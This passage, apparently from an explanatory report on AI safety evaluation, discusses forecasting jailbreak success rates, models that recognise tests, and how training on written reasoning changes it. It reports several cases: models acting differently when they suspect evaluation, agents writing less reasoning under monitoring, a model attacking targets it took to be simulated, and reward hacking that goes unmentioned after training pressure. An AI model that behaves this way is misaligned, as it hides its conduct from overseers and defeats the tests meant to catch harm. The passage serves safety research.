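| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
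| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

Small probabilities also add up. If 100,000 users each send a different prompt, and each prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was too low in 72%.

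Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses were probably between two tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under 0.02. Still, a developer who needs to know whether a failure will happen once a day or once a year can't rely on a single forecast.

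Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled the model's answers repeatedly and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the model only had to choose between two written options, and its choices may not predict what it would do as an agent.

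The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluator, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest elicitation probability to monitor a model after release, which would let the developer update the forecast as users' requests change.

### Models that recognise tests

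All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

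Suppose a model recognises 96% of test cases as tests and always behaves well in those, but fails in 5% of the cases it takes to be real. Its failure rate in the test is 0.2%, so it has a 55% chance of passing all 300 cases. If it passes, the evaluator would report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but the rate in use would be 5% if the model takes all its users to be real. Adding more test cases of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.2% rate more precise.

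A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting any differently. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, a judge model searched Mythos 5.2's internal activity for evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice, and found it in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

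This objection is reasonable because the effect could go either way. A model that suspects a test might behave better to get a good result, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The second seems closer to what happened with Mythos 5, which often reasoned that its real targets were simulated. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

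An evaluator could report results separately for runs with and without signs that the model recognised the test. This comparison would help, but it could mislead if the more obvious tests were also easier, or if the model recognised some tests without showing any sign of it.

### Pressure on a measure

A measure can also stop working when developers train a model to do well on it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model uses shortcuts to get a high score without properly doing the task.

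During training, the model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 888 of them. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, it would take 1,260 by the end but mention only about 800. An evaluator who counted the mentions would see an apparent 10% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts. In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run that showed the drop was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

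The same thing could happen with a gamma-style criterion. If a developer rewarded a model for passing it, the model could learn to do well on one easy paraphrase of each prompt without improving on the prompts themselves. Keeping some test cases and graders out of training would reduce this risk. But a developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best score on the reserved cases is still selecting for that score, and some of that version's lead may come from failures the graders missed.
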